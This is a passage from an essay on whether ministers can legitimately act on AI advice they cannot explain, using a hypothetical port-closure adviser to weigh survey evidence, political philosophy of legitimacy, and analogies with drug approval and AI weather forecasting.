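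Officials have mostly pointed to a formula after something went wrong. In 2020, after school exams were cancelled because of Covid-19, England's exam regulator used a statistical formula to adjust the grades that teachers had predicted for 18-year-olds, lowering nearly 40% of them. Pupils protested, and four days after the results came out the government went back to the teachers' grades. Boris Johnson, then prime minister, told pupils later that month that a "mutant algorithm" had almost derailed their results. The head of the regulator and the top civil servant in the education department soon left their posts, while the education secretary kept his for another year. Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, describe a similar case from the pandemic. After a vaccine plan put administrators ahead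 of frontline healthcare workers, the officials responsible blamed a "very complex algorithm", which turned out to be a fairly simple formula that people had written by hand.

Neither formula was opaque. The exam regulator had published a technical report of about 300 pages on its method, but this did not save the policy, because pupils could see that the results were unfair to them. Explaining how a system works therefore offers no protection if people reject its results.

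A minister who cites the AI system has no reason to offer, and listeners may also take the answer as an admission that the minister did not really make the decision. A minister who overrules the nation's epidemiologists and orders a closure on the system's advice has to persuade the public both that the closure is justified and that someone they elected is still in charge.

### Leaders who used chatbots

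The second worry dominated the best-known case so far. In August 2025 Ulf Kristersson, the prime minister of Sweden, told the newspaper *Dagens industri* that he often used AI chatbots, including ChatGPT and the French service Le Chat, for a "second opinion", asking them what others had done and whether the government should think the complete opposite. According to PC Gamer's *'We didn't vote for ChatGPT'*, Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, replied that the more he relied on AI for simple things, the greater the risk of overconfidence in it. She added, "We didn't vote for ChatGPT." Kristersson's spokesperson said that he never entered sensitive information. Another critic found this insufficient, because a competent analyst could piece together the government's strategy from small clues that ended up with American technology companies. Tobias Wikström defended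 Kristersson in a *Dagens industri* editorial, saying that the prime minister of course understood that he could not simply trust the answers.

The critics objected that the system was unreliable, unelected and insecure. In the reported exchange, nobody complained that Kristersson could not explain a decision, and he had given them no reason to. He used the chatbot for second opinions, which presuppose a first, and for questions such as "what have other countries done?", whose answers anyone can look up. The argument in his defence also works only for weak advice, because Wikström could reassure readers by saying that the prime minister did not trust the chatbot, while the port minister would have to say that he did trust the AI's advice.

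Two British ministers have been more careful. In June 2026 Tech.eu reported that, according to a freedom-of-information reply, neither the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, nor the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had used ChatGPT or another chatbot for ministerial business since taking office in September 2025. Kendall's predecessor, Peter Kyle, had used ChatGPT for policy advice and to ask which podcasts he should appear on. A government spokesperson said that a range of AI tools supported the work ministers direct, and that ministers were "making the final decisions- as the public would expect".

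The port minister could truthfully say the same, but the public would learn only who made the decision, and an MP who asked why would still have no answer.

In November 2026 a photographer caught one of Prime Minister Andy Burnham's speechwriters on a train, using ChatGPT to get feedback on a draft speech. A Downing Street spokesperson said that Burnham wrote most of his own speeches and that the draft already existed when the aide consulted the chatbot. The suggestions reportedly went unused. LBC's *Andy Burnham cracks ChatGPT joke during PMQs after aide spotted using AI* reports that Burnham then drew laughter from MPs by telling the Commons that he had held meetings that morning and that, according to ChatGPT, he would hold more later that day.

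All three cases involved minor use. They show that leaders find the subject awkward and play it down, but none shows a leader giving up a decision because it came from an AI system. Leaders may rely on AI more than these cases suggest, since these are the ones that became public. *AI use surges among policymakers* (Hawkins 2026), an Axios report, describes a survey of 2,060 American federal policymakers and senior staff by the consultancy Penta Group. In the survey, 27% said that AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17% in 2025, which put AI on a par with experts and web searches. An official whose view was shaped by AI may have learned good arguments from it, and can then give those arguments without mentioning their source.

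### Accuracy against explanation

Polls suggest the British spokesperson judged the public's expectations correctly. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports a Morning Consult survey of 1,976 American adults, 79% of whom said a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force. The figure was 81% among both Democrats and Republicans. The survey question did not cover whether that human must understand the advice.

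Pickering and colleagues surveyed 990 people in the United Kingdom and 2,117 in Japan. In both countries, respondents were more willing to let AI help members of parliament make better decisions than to let AI or robots decide in their place, and resistance to handing over decisions was especially strong in the UK. Unexplainable advice blurs this distinction, because a minister who can't assess it may do little more than approve it. A later study by the same researchers, *Support for AI in Public Administration* (Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara, 2026), found that people in both countries were fairly open to AI in routine administration but less so where decisions were complex or left much to an official's judgement, and closing a port is a complex decision that also depends heavily on judgement.

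Answers to general questions like these can mislead, because respondents don't have to give anything up. Nussberger and colleagues asked people to make trade-offs in seven studies with 2,475 participants in all. The paper appeared in October 2022, weeks before the release of ChatGPT, so participants answered before most of them had used such a system.

In the first study, 170 Americans read about twenty uses of AI and rated how important it was that each system be explainable "even if it performs accurately". The median rating was 4 on a scale from 1 to 5. Half read about systems that recommend and half about systems that decide, and their ratings did not differ significantly. Average ratings were about 3.7 in further studies with representative samples in the United States (258 people) and the UK (246). People cared more about explanations when the stakes were high or the system rationed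 something scarce, such as vaccines.

The researchers then asked participants to trade explanation against accuracy by moving a slider between an AI that was "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" and one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. On average, participants leaned modestly towards accuracy, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, both in a sample of 112 and in a representative American sample of 1,344. Higher stakes made people want explanations more but also strengthened their preference for accuracy over explanation, though the second effect was extremely small in the larger sample.

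If voters think like these participants, the port minister has less to fear than premise 1 implies. One end of the slider almost describes the port adviser. But the researchers told participants that the system was accurate, while voters would have only the minister's word, which the opposition would dispute. Nussberger and colleagues also note that defining accuracy as making fewer mistakes may have made it sound more attractive. Their participants judged decisions about individuals, such as who gets a vaccine or a job, without learning how any of the decisions turned out.

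British respondents made a similar trade in an experiment on two ordinary administrative tasks, processing work visas and parking permits. Horvath, James and colleagues (2023), in *Citizens' acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, surveyed 2,143 people in December 2019 and asked each to choose between systems shown in pairs. The researchers varied every feature at random, which let them estimate how much each feature raised or lowered the chance that people would pick a system.

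| Change in the system | Visas | Parking, little official discretion | Parking, much official discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm 99% accurate instead of 80% | +18 points | +15 | +11 |
| No right of appeal | −9 | −11 | −12 |
| Details of the algorithm not available | −3 | −5 | −3 |
| Human makes 75% of the decision instead of none | +4 | +3 | +1 (not significant) |

Accuracy mattered to respondents several times more than transparency. But transparency here meant only that people could ask for details of how the algorithm worked, which few applicants would do and fewer would understand. The right of appeal mattered two to four times as much as transparency. Respondents apparently cared more about being able to challenge a decision than about learning how the algorithm worked, and in the port case importers and MPs could still challenge the minister. It is hard to challenge a decision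 without knowing the grounds for it, though, so an appeal against the port closure would be less useful than an appeal against a refused visa.

### What a warning does

These experiments measured which system people would choose. Leaders also need to know what happens to trust in government once people learn that nobody can follow the system's reasoning. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, tested this on 1,198 people in the UK. Each read three descriptions of government work, on tax, welfare benefits and bail. Some descriptions had human officials doing the task, and others had AI doing it and set out the benefits. The rest added a paragraph to the AI version warning about one problem, such as growing dependence on AI or decisions that people could not effectively challenge. The warning closest to the port case, on what the researchers call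 assessability, was that AI decisions are opaque.

Reading only about the benefits of AI raised average trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71 on a seven-point scale, though it also made people feel slightly less in control. When respondents also read the warning about opacity, trust fell below its level in the human version. Agreement with statements such as "we are losing control over the important decisions of government" rose from 4.14 to 5.43. Between 66% and 71% of the people who read one of the three warnings wanted the state to use less AI.

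This result does not necessarily contradict the slider study, because the two designs put people in different positions. Nussberger's participants weighed accuracy against explanation, knowing exactly how much of one they would lose for the other. Wuttke's participants read that AI made routine services more efficient and then read a paragraph about what could go wrong, but they were not told that the system made correct decisions more often than officials did. The opacity paragraph also raised concerns about data privacy, so some of the loss of trust may have been unrelated to explanation. Wuttke's study also had no condition in which human officials were equally hard to scrutinise.

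Wuttke and colleagues' result is probably the better guide to the minister's first week. In the Commons, the leader of the opposition would make the arguments in the warning paragraph and mention the epidemiologists. The minister would have to explain the benefit, which is that an epidemic has not happened. Nussberger and colleagues' result may fit better later, if people become familiar with the adviser and its record becomes as well known as that of a central bank or a weather service.

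Familiarity may not be enough, however. King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* describes an experiment in which Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv randomly assigned more than 1,500 workers to a human or an algorithmic manager. Having an "AI boss" changed the workers' job satisfaction and performance but not their views on AI in policing, welfare or education, whether their experience had been good or bad.

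### Whether an emergency helps

A minister who cannot give a reason for a decision might hope to rely on fear instead, since people who believe their country is in danger may accept unusual ways of making decisions. Lünich, Roth and Starke (2026), in *With AI through the energy crisis?*, tested this on 1,205 Germans in the summer of 2022, when Russia's invasion of Ukraine had disrupted gas supplies and Germany wanted to build wind turbines faster. Respondents read about one of two ways to choose the sites. In one, an AI system proposed locations using technical, geographical and demographic data as well as local opinion. In the other, a council of citizens proposed them. In both cases, a regional authority approved the proposals. Half of each group also read a quotation from the economics minister, Robert Habeck, who called the dispute over energy a weapon.

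Respondents rated the AI version about 0.23 points lower on a five-point scale for whether people like them could influence the process. The researchers found no detectable difference in whether respondents thought the process was fair, whether they thought it would achieve its goals, or whether they accepted the decision. The estimates were precise enough to rule out a gap of more than about a fifth of a point on any of these. The security message made no significant difference to any of the results and did not make people more willing to accept the AI.

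These findings are mixed news for the port minister. People accepted an AI's proposals about as readily as a citizens' council's, provided that an official signed them off. The gap in influence may not be about AI, since a citizens' council is unusually participatory and, as Lünich and colleagues say, a comparison with ordinary planning might have produced a smaller gap. But invoking national danger did not make people more willing to accept the AI's proposals. This was a weak test, because the war was in the news every day and respondents who had not seen the quotation already rated the security threat near the middle of the scale. Siting a wind farm also takes years, so respondents had no reason to think that waiting for an explanation would be dangerous. The study therefore did not test an appeal to urgency, such as a minister saying that the infected ships will dock on Tuesday.

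The AI in that experiment also did not rely on secret information. Respondents could read what sort of data it used, and a sceptical resident could look at a proposed hillside and argue about it.

### The experiment nobody has run

No published experiment appears to test how voters judge a head of government who follows an AI's recommendation against expert opinion. Lünich and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Starke and Lünich on the European Commission's use of AI in decisions, which found no difference in perceived fairness between human decisions and decisions that humans made with AI support. The Commission is a political body, but most Europeans could not name its members. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) puts participants in the role of city managers, who make a forecast, receive advice from an AI or a human expert and then revise it. The experiment measures how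 far they rely on the advice, but not how residents would judge them. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, asked officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, who do not have to win elections, what would make them trust AI in strategic-level decisions.

Military research comes closer on the question of blame. Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025), in *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, ran three survey experiments on how a weapon's autonomy affects public support for using force, and how much Americans blame drone operators when a mistake kills civilians. Those operators rank far below the person who chose the war. Another study compared strikes that relied on AI with strikes that relied on human analysts. According to a reader's comment on Schneier (2026), *AI for Military Support*, it found that people's preference for human analysts shrank when they could see the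 AI's source data. This second-hand account of one result deserves little weight. If the result holds up, it would matter to the port minister, who may be able to publish the data the AI adviser used even though nobody can explain how the adviser interpreted it.

The existing studies can't settle premise 1. Their cases are hypothetical, so no respondent loses wages because of a decision. The decisions are also mostly small, and the AI systems are at best accurate, never better than every expert in the country. Three of the four main experiments collected their data before ChatGPT existed.

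In a better test, respondents would read that the prime minister has closed the main port. His defence of the closure would vary at random: epidemiologists recommended it, an AI adviser with 300 correct forecasts recommended it, or he can't discuss the source. The test would also vary whether the country's experts object, since their silence might help him more than any explanation. The outcome would vary too. Some respondents would read that no epidemic came, and others that a neighbouring country received the same warning, kept its ports open and had an epidemic. The neighbour's epidemic would suggest what the closure prevented, which respondents can't see from a successful closure alone.

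## Whether legitimate government requires reasons that citizens can understand

Even a well-designed survey would show only what people are willing to accept. A minister could close the port lawfully, get through the evening's questions and rise in the polls, and still have had no right to close it. Philosophers call the right to rule legitimacy, and a government that people obey and like can still lack it. They disagree about how much the right includes, but Brinkmann (2023), in *The Intransparency of Political Legitimacy*, takes it as common ground that it includes at least a permission to coerce. Closing the port coerces the captains whose ships the coastguard turns away.

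Critics of automated government often say that it lacks legitimacy, but according to *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024), they have mostly not engaged with the political philosophy literature on legitimacy. That literature contains the strongest case for a moral version of premise 1, that leaders wrong citizens by acting on reasons the citizens can't assess, even if courts and voters would allow it.

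### Reasons that everyone could accept

The American philosopher John Rawls gave the best-known account of this idea in *Political Liberalism* (1993). He thought that citizens of a free country will always disagree about religion and how to live, yet the state enforces the same laws on all of them. Under his liberal principle of legitimacy, political power is legitimate only if its holders use it under a constitution whose essentials we can reasonably expect all citizens to endorse, in the light of "principles and ideals acceptable to their common human reason". People who argue about those essentials should therefore offer public reasons, which are reasons that everyone can accept. Brinkmann explains that, on Rawls's account, everyone must also know that everyone else can accept them. A legislator may privately believe that God forbids a practice, but cannot offer that belief to atheists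 as the justification for banning it.

Rawls wrote for people who disagree about values, but everybody at the port shares the relevant value. Importers, dockworkers and judges all understand the reason "We want to prevent an epidemic" and would accept it if an epidemic were coming, but they can't find out whether one is. Rawls allowed public argument to draw on the conclusions of science when these are not controversial, and a forecast that every epidemiologist rejects is controversial. The moral question is whether it is enough for citizens to understand the minister's reason when they cannot assess it.

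It is also unclear whether Rawls's principle covers a port closure. He meant it for constitutional essentials such as voting rights and freedom of worship, and a ten-day closure under an existing statute is a much smaller matter. Some of his successors do apply his test to individual laws and decisions, and Brinkmann points out that philosophers outside Rawls's school ask something similar of the political order as a whole. Jeremy Waldron wants that order to be explainable "at the tribunal of each person's understanding". Thomas Christiano holds that ordinary people must be able to see that just institutions are just. Bernard Williams, who distrusted moral theories of politics, still held that political structures must "make sense" to the people who live under them. Someone who rejects Rawls's theory therefore still has to answer the demand for intelligible reasons.

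### "What makes them boss?"

The political philosopher David Estlund is more interested than Rawls in whether governments decide well. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), he argues that democratic decisions bind people partly because democratic procedures tend to produce just decisions. This view can lead to an argument for epistocracy, or rule by those who know best, which the legal philosopher John Danaher sets out in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016). The argument is that some political decisions are better than others, whatever procedure produces them, and that some people in any society are better at identifying the better ones. It concludes that decisions are more likely to be legitimate if those people hold most or all of the power.

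In *Reply to Commentators*, Estlund (2009) accepts that some people know better than others but denies that this gives them a right to rule. He asks of anyone who claims such a right: "They might be correct, but what makes them boss?" He holds that a political justification must use terms acceptable to all "qualified" points of view, his deliberately bland replacement for Rawls's "reasonable". Qualified people disagree about religion, so religious doctrine cannot justify a law. They would also disagree about who the wise are. In the United States, for example, graduates were at times overwhelmingly white, male, wealthy and Christian. If such a group were given extra votes, a non-graduate could reasonably suspect that its narrow outlook cancelled the benefits of its education, in ways that nobody is in a position to check.

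A similar doubt applies to a machine that forecasts epidemics, even though it belongs to no class or church. A dockworker may agree that the machine predicts outbreaks better than anyone alive and still doubt that it gives ten days of wages the weight they deserve, since nobody can see what went into its recommendation. *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) makes the general point that being able to detect errors does not confer the right to decide which errors matter. Plato's philosopher-kings, Jeremy Bentham's arithmetic of happiness and the central planners whom Friedrich Hayek criticised all rested on the assumption that whoever sees more governs better.

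Estlund's argument concerns formal power, such as extra votes, and the adviser has none as long as the minister can refuse its advice. He also offers little support for his requirement. When the philosopher David Enoch pointed this out, Estlund conceded that he mostly defends it against objections and otherwise presents it as an extension of religious toleration. He has no general account of who counts as qualified. At the port, a dockworker who believes that all computers lie presumably cannot veto the closure, while an epidemiologist who has studied the evidence and found no danger presumably counts as qualified. Most citizens would fall in between, distrusting a machine they know little about, and Estlund does not settle whether they qualify.

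### Danaher's argument from opacity

Danaher models his argument about machines on Estlund's. He uses "algocracy" for a system of government in which computer algorithms organise the information officials use to make decisions, and so shape what people in the system can do. Officials may still sign every decision. He thinks legitimacy depends on both a procedure's results and how it treats people, because a test of results alone could excuse treating witnesses cruelly if that made verdicts more accurate.

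1. Legitimate decision-making procedures must allow people to participate in them and to comprehend them.
2. Growing reliance on algorithmic systems limits how far people can do either.
3. So growing reliance on these systems threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Premise 1 includes a comprehensibility condition, and it matters how much understanding this condition requires. Danaher considers a program that picks out likely tax evaders. He argues that taxpayers need to know more than what the program does and that it does it well. In his view, a state that respects its citizens as moral equals must let them scrutinise the factors that make the program work, though not in extremely fine detail. By that standard, telling the public that the adviser's forecasts have always come true would not be enough.

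Danaher supports premise 2 by pointing out that companies and governments keep their programs secret, that machine-learning systems work out their own rules, which their programmers often can't explain, and that engineers add each new program to a tangle of older ones. He gives the example of an Amazon warehouse where an algorithm puts each item wherever there is shelf space. The workers know the purpose is efficiency, but they can't find anything without the algorithm. Danaher fears that government could gradually become like this without anyone objecting, because each step brings a real benefit.

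The conclusion is about growing reliance, so it is a weak objection to closing one port once, when the legislature, the courts and the next election would all still be there. It is a better objection to a government that acts on unexplainable advice a hundred times a year, until its officials can no longer work out answers for themselves. Even then, Danaher doesn't recommend refusing such systems. Understaffed tax authorities could collect much more with their help, and he thinks that anyone who wants better results would often do well to defer to them. He looks for ways to keep people involved, but doubts that any of them would be enough alone.

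### Being able to tell

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, argues that power must serve justified ends, be used in the right way, and be held by people with the right to use it. By preventing an epidemic, a closure meets only the first condition. The other two lead to what he calls the publicity requirement, that reasonably competent members of the political community must be able to determine that officials are using power legitimately and with proper authority. He imagines a town that appoints 1,000 litter constables by a secret random draw and keeps no record of it. The next day, one of them orders a passer-by to pick up some litter. Even if the draw did pick this constable, nobody can confirm it, and Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give its constables any authority.

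Citizens therefore need to be able to find out which rules the officials applied, what evidence they used, whether they treated like cases alike, and who authorised whom. They don't need to know why the forecast is right. Officials don't have to explain every decision, as long as they could do so on request. Where secrecy is necessary, they can explain themselves to the public's representatives instead. The port minister does fairly well on this test because she can name the statute, admit that the decision was hers, publish the log of 300 forecasts and say who checked them.

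Lazar also wants explanations to show that a decision is robust, meaning that a small change in the data would not have reversed it. Engineers could test this without knowing how the adviser works, by altering its inputs and running it again. But he wants officials to make the right decision for the right reasons too, and the minister can't show this. The adviser may have detected that merchants reroute their cargo before an outbreak. That would predict an epidemic but give no reason to think that closing the port would prevent it.

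Lazar's argument from self-government is less convincing. He compares a community that relies on opaque systems to someone who makes every decision by horoscope and happens to do very well. Lazar thinks this person is less self-determining than someone who makes the same choices and understands why they are right. But the comparison is weak because the AI adviser has a tested record, while the person using horoscopes is merely lucky. Relying on the adviser is more like following a reliable compass without knowing any physics, while still deciding where to go. The horoscope comparison fits better when the adviser also sets the goal. Advice to close a port, for example, already contains a judgement about how much trade a life is worth. A minister would govern more in her citizens' name if she asked the adviser what would happen under each policy and made that judgement herself.

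Lazar also considers the objection that accuracy matters more than explanation when the stakes are high, as patients show when they prefer a drug that works to one that doctors can explain. He replies that the same reasoning would excuse a wise dictator, and that medicine is a special case, because trials can measure results and doctors usually want what their patients want. Whether a record of measured results is itself a reason is a separate question. But he concedes that legitimacy comes in degrees, and that a sufficiently weighty end can sometimes justify an act that lacks it. If the minister expects a hundred thousand deaths, his view doesn't imply that anyone ought to stop her from acting on advice she can't explain. It counts much more strongly against using such advice to set next year's harbour fees, where little would be lost by waiting for a reason.

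### Experts are hard to follow too

Few citizens could explain how a central bank sets interest rates or why a regulator approved a drug. If legitimate government requires citizens to understand such decisions, much existing government is illegitimate. Danaher anticipates this objection. He accepts that people already defer to experts, but calls this a compromise that we should probably overcome if we could. The reply is honest, but it means the port closure would share its defect with many decisions that few people consider illegitimate.

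In *Legitimacy and automated decisions*, Chomanski (2022) argues that the requirement that citizens can understand government decisions is hard to fix by loosening it. If people need only be able to understand a decision in principle, the requirement is too weak. He compares this to a city that must consult its residents before changing the law and holds an open meeting in a place they can reach only by helicopter. That would not be a proper consultation, and learning to read algorithms is also beyond most people's means. If people must actually understand the decision, the requirement will almost never be met, because one vote rarely changes anything and it is rational not to spend years studying for it. Chomanski suggests treating a lack of comprehensibility as only a prima facie reason to think a decision less legitimate, and requiring the government to show that something outweighs it.

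Chomanski thinks better decisions can outweigh a loss of transparency. In his story, Queen Oona judges criminal cases with the usual human failings, and is harsher when she is hungry or her polo team has lost. She then hires a sage who looks at the same evidence and gives a verdict and a degree of confidence, but never a reason. Independent auditors find that Oona's judgments become more accurate with the sage's advice. Later they find that the sage alone would do better still, and Oona defers to her whenever they disagree. Chomanski believes we should welcome each change. He also thinks we would lose little transparency, because real judges are poor at describing their own reasoning. In one study, judges who set bail said they considered a complex set of factors, including the defendant's ties to the community, but in practice they followed the prosecutor's recommendation.

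Lazar can answer the evidence about judges, because the explanations he asks for describe the procedure, the evidence and the stated rationale. An institution can supply these without knowing what went on in anyone's head. Oona's sage is a harder case for him, but that story assumes that auditors can score exactly the kind of verdict in question. The minister has no such scores, because the 300 checks covered only forecasts.

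Unlike the port adviser's reasoning, a human expert's can be checked by other people who learn the subject. The dockworker may know no epidemiology, but his daughter could study it and tell him where the ministry went wrong, and rival scientists make careers out of doing so. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) argues that theories of governance take this for granted by assuming that rulers and ruled have comparable minds. It considers a superintelligent system with a role in government. If citizens can't follow the system's reasoning, its reasons aren't public, and it fails Rawls's test. It also fails that of the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that legitimate law must come out of discussion among free and equal citizens. A superintelligence that explained itself perfectly would still fail Habermas's test, because it would be handing down its conclusions.

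Danaher makes a similar point by asking whether drugs or implants that improved human thinking would help. He concludes that they could protect citizens from rule by clever people but not from opaque machines. Even if everyone could think as well as the best epidemiologist, and so could argue with epidemiologists, they still could not argue with the port adviser.

The 2026 paper is about a machine that governs, whereas the port adviser only advises, so the objection based on Habermas mostly doesn't apply. The objection still gives a reason to revise the comprehensibility condition. Someone independent of the government should be able to examine the grounds for a decision and tell citizens if those grounds are bad, even if citizens can't understand the grounds themselves. Central banks and drug regulators meet this revised condition, but the port closure doesn't, because outsiders can examine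 only the adviser's record.

### Whether opacity is itself a wrong

Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, argues that opacity makes government illegitimate only when it leads to breaches of what the public is owed. For example, someone who loses a welfare benefit and can't learn why may also lose any real chance to appeal. If this is right, the minister should ask which rights the closure would violate. She might meet the objection by compensating the dockworkers and giving importers a quick hearing, without explaining the forecast any better. Volkov adds that duties to the public do not seem to apply to algorithmic decision-makers in the same sense, so the usual standards have less force against them. This makes it harder to say what is wrong with rule by machine, but the minister still has all the duties of any other minister.

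Lazar would reply that opacity is a wrong in itself, whether or not it leads to others. Suppose the dockworkers suspect that the adviser preferred closing the port to grounding flights because it gives more weight to business travellers, and nobody can tell them whether they are right. For Lazar, people who cannot tell whether the powerful are treating them as equals do not have equal standing, even if the treatment is fair. This is a strong claim, since it implies that no government could treat its citizens as equals in secret.

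Brinkmann denies the assumption behind this requirement, that people must be able to tell whether power is legitimate. He starts from the widely held view that extreme injustice makes a government illegitimate, but ordinary people cannot always recognise such injustice. Societies that depended on slavery or colonial exploitation contained people of normal intelligence who weren't in a position to see that anything was wrong. So a government can be illegitimate without its citizens being able to know it. He adds that if legitimacy depended on what people can already see, nobody could use the idea to criticise a society whose institutions had taught everyone to accept them.

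The usual reply is that legitimacy is supposed to settle what people should do when they disagree, and it can't do that if they can't find out who has it. Brinkmann answers that the concept has other uses, including criticism, and that governments can function when many people obey out of habit or self-interest.

Brinkmann's argument from injustice shows that people can fail to notice illegitimate power. Lazar requires that people can recognise legitimate power, which they might be able to do in a well-run state even if a worse one could hide its crimes. One of Brinkmann's examples does bear on Lazar's claim: a radical feminist government might have a right to rule even over sexists who are incapable of seeing that it does. But other people in that country can see it. His paper opens with a case closer to the port minister's, in which a government conscripts a man called Anthony for a war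 that is just for reasons known only to a few politicians. Brinkmann finds it troubling to make Anthony fight, although he thinks a government's legitimacy can be hidden in this way. Anthony's leaders at least know why the war is just. The port minister doesn't know why the closure is right, so she could claim at most that it probably is.

### Blind deference

Cristina Lafont argues in *Democracy Without Shortcuts* that citizens should be able to endorse the laws they live under, and she objects to arrangements that make them defer blindly to others' judgement. If the only stated reason for a closure is that a machine recommended it, that looks like a clear example of such an arrangement. *Between Full Endorsement and Blind Deference* (Goodin, 2020) quotes her test: "deference is blind if there is no such capacity for control". By that test, the minister doesn't defer blindly to the adviser,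 because she can refuse the advice. Citizens don't defer blindly to the minister either, because they can vote her government out, although they can't do so within ten days.

Goodin thinks control is the wrong test. In his view, deference is blind when people do something just because someone says so. A passenger on a sinking ship obeys the captain because the passenger judges that an orderly evacuation will save lives and that the captain is the best person to organise it. Patients likewise follow doctors whom they judge to know more than they do. These people use their own judgement in deciding to rely on someone else, and Goodin holds that this is enough, provided they have assessed how well the other party's beliefs and values fit their own.

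This helps the minister more than it helps the dockworkers. She has looked at the record and decided to trust it. But Goodin says his argument gives nobody grounds to demand deference from people it doesn't persuade, and a dockworker who doubts the adviser still has to stay at home. The record is also evidence only of the adviser's accuracy, while Goodin's test also covers values.

Goodin describes one way to spread well-founded trust. Before Australia's 1999 referendum on becoming a republic, a sample of citizens met to study the question, and many changed their minds about how to choose a president. He argues that people who learned of this from television could reasonably change their own minds too, since they had seen what people like them thought after studying the question. A government could convene a similar panel to examine the adviser's record and question the officials who tested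 it. It would have to do this before the emergency. Some dockworkers would still disagree with the panel, as they are entitled to.

### Three versions of the closure

In the original case, a minister reads the recommendation and decides. Estlund has little to object to, because the adviser has no power and the minister was elected. The decision meets Lafont's test and partly meets Lazar's. The closure is less legitimate than one the country's epidemiologists had examined and supported, because nobody outside the government can say whether its grounds are good. That is a reason for the government to let outsiders test the system in advance and to use it sparingly. But it doesn't seem strong enough to show that a minister who expects mass deaths should do nothing.

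All of this assumes that the minister could in practice refuse the AI's advice. If she has followed it forty times in a row and her officials no longer prepare alternatives, she no longer controls the decision, so voters' control over her does not give them control over it.

An adviser might instead give reasons that only a dozen specialists can follow. Danaher is pessimistic about this case because courts and citizens would have to rely on the specialists without the confidence to challenge them, and rule by experts would replace rule by machines. He notes that computer scientists often call a system interpretable when trained colleagues can interpret it, which he considers insufficient for politics. But governments already rely on specialists in this way, and the arrangement satisfies the revised condition that somebody independent can examine the grounds. It is the most legitimate of the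 three versions, as long as the specialists are independent. If they all worked for the company that built the adviser, or all used the adviser to interpret the evidence, their agreement would add little assurance.

The last version is a statute that obliges the minister to close the port whenever the adviser recommends it. In one respect this looks better than leaving the choice to her, because an elected legislature has openly authorised the adviser and everybody knows the rule in advance. Lazar counts both in favour of legitimacy. Goodin can also describe people as governing themselves when they choose a decision procedure and abide by its results.

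But Estlund's question now applies fully, because the law has given the adviser formal power over everyone who uses the port. To justify that power, the adviser's superiority would have to be beyond qualified disagreement, and the country's epidemiologists disagree. Oona could stop deferring to her sage at any time, but the minister would need a new act of parliament to stop deferring to the adviser. The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (2025) argues that a liberal state depends on officials' capacity for internal resistance, which this law has removed. It would also be hard to hold anyone accountable, because the minister would say she had no choice, and the legislators would say they had voted years ago and knew nothing of this recommendation.

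A legislature that wanted most of the speed with fewer drawbacks could require the minister either to follow the recommendation or to publish her reasons for refusing. She would then have to explain only a refusal, which she could do by citing every epidemiologist in the country.

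## Whether a record of being right counts as a reason

Before a legislature or a citizens' panel can endorse the adviser, it has to decide how much weight to give the log of 300 correct forecasts. According to premise 3, the log has no weight in public debate.

The minister could defend the closure with a direct reason or a source reason. A direct reason, such as "Ships from three foreign ports carry the disease," is about the epidemic and supports the closure no matter who gives it. A source reason, such as "The adviser has been right 300 times," supports the closure only by making the adviser's forecast more believable.

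Both kinds of reason are evidence. Anyone who learns that a forecaster who has been right 300 times in a row expects an epidemic should think an epidemic more likely, so premise 3 is false if it means that a record is no reason at all. Its defenders must mean that a source reason is too weak, or of the wrong kind, to support a major public act.

Source reasons do have weaknesses that direct reasons lack. If the minister knows that ships from three ports carry the disease, she can let in ships from everywhere else and reopen the port when the crews test clean. The adviser's record supports only the exact recommendation and doesn't help her adjust it if circumstances change. Source reasons are also hard to refute. Finding no cases at the three ports would refute the direct reason, but the adviser would still have a record of 300 correct forecasts.

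Even so, governments rely on source reasons, or something like them, in at least two areas where mistakes kill people.

### Drugs that work for unknown reasons

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not require a company to know how its drug works. As *Computational analyses of mechanism of action (MoA)* explains, a drug can be approved if it shows safety and some efficacy. Metformin, a treatment for type 2 diabetes, entered clinical trials in the 1980s, and researchers still don't fully understand how it works.

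Drugs with unclear mechanisms are a small minority of approvals. Lau and Seifert (2025), in *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA*, classified the new drugs that American and European regulators approved between 2013 and 2023. They put 49 of the FDA's 583 drugs (8%) and 12 of the European Medicines Agency's 424 (3%) in a category for unclear mechanisms. The labelling rule for older drugs in the eCFR, the online edition of America's federal regulations, requires the label to state when nobody knows how the drug acts.

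Officials can therefore defend a major decision without knowing why it works. But the comparison helps the port minister less than it seems to, because a randomised trial gives evidence about the drug itself, while the adviser's log gives evidence about the adviser, and each recommendation it makes is new. A closer medical parallel would be a chemist whose last 300 drugs all worked and who now offers another. The FDA might be eager to see the new drug tested, but it would not approve the drug on the chemist's record.

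### Forecasters who follow a model they can't explain

Weather forecasting is more like the port case, because every storm is new and forecasters judge a model by how it did on earlier ones. Traditional models solve the physical equations of the atmosphere, while AI models learn patterns from decades of past weather and apply them to current conditions. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett, of the US National Hurricane Center, says that researchers are still working to help forecasters understand why an AI model gives its answer.

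Official forecasters have used these models anyway since 2025. That February, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental body, put one into operation alongside its physics-based model. ECMWF (2025) announced gains of up to 20% on some measures, and ECMWF's *Newsletter #187* reports that medium-range errors typically fall by 5–15%.

The Hurricane Center began using AI models in its real-time work in the 2025 season, after testing them with its partners. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026) measured the distance between each storm's forecast and actual positions in *Forecast Verification Report*. The table gives average errors for the Atlantic in nautical miles, excluding the first two storms, for which Google DeepMind's model was not yet available.

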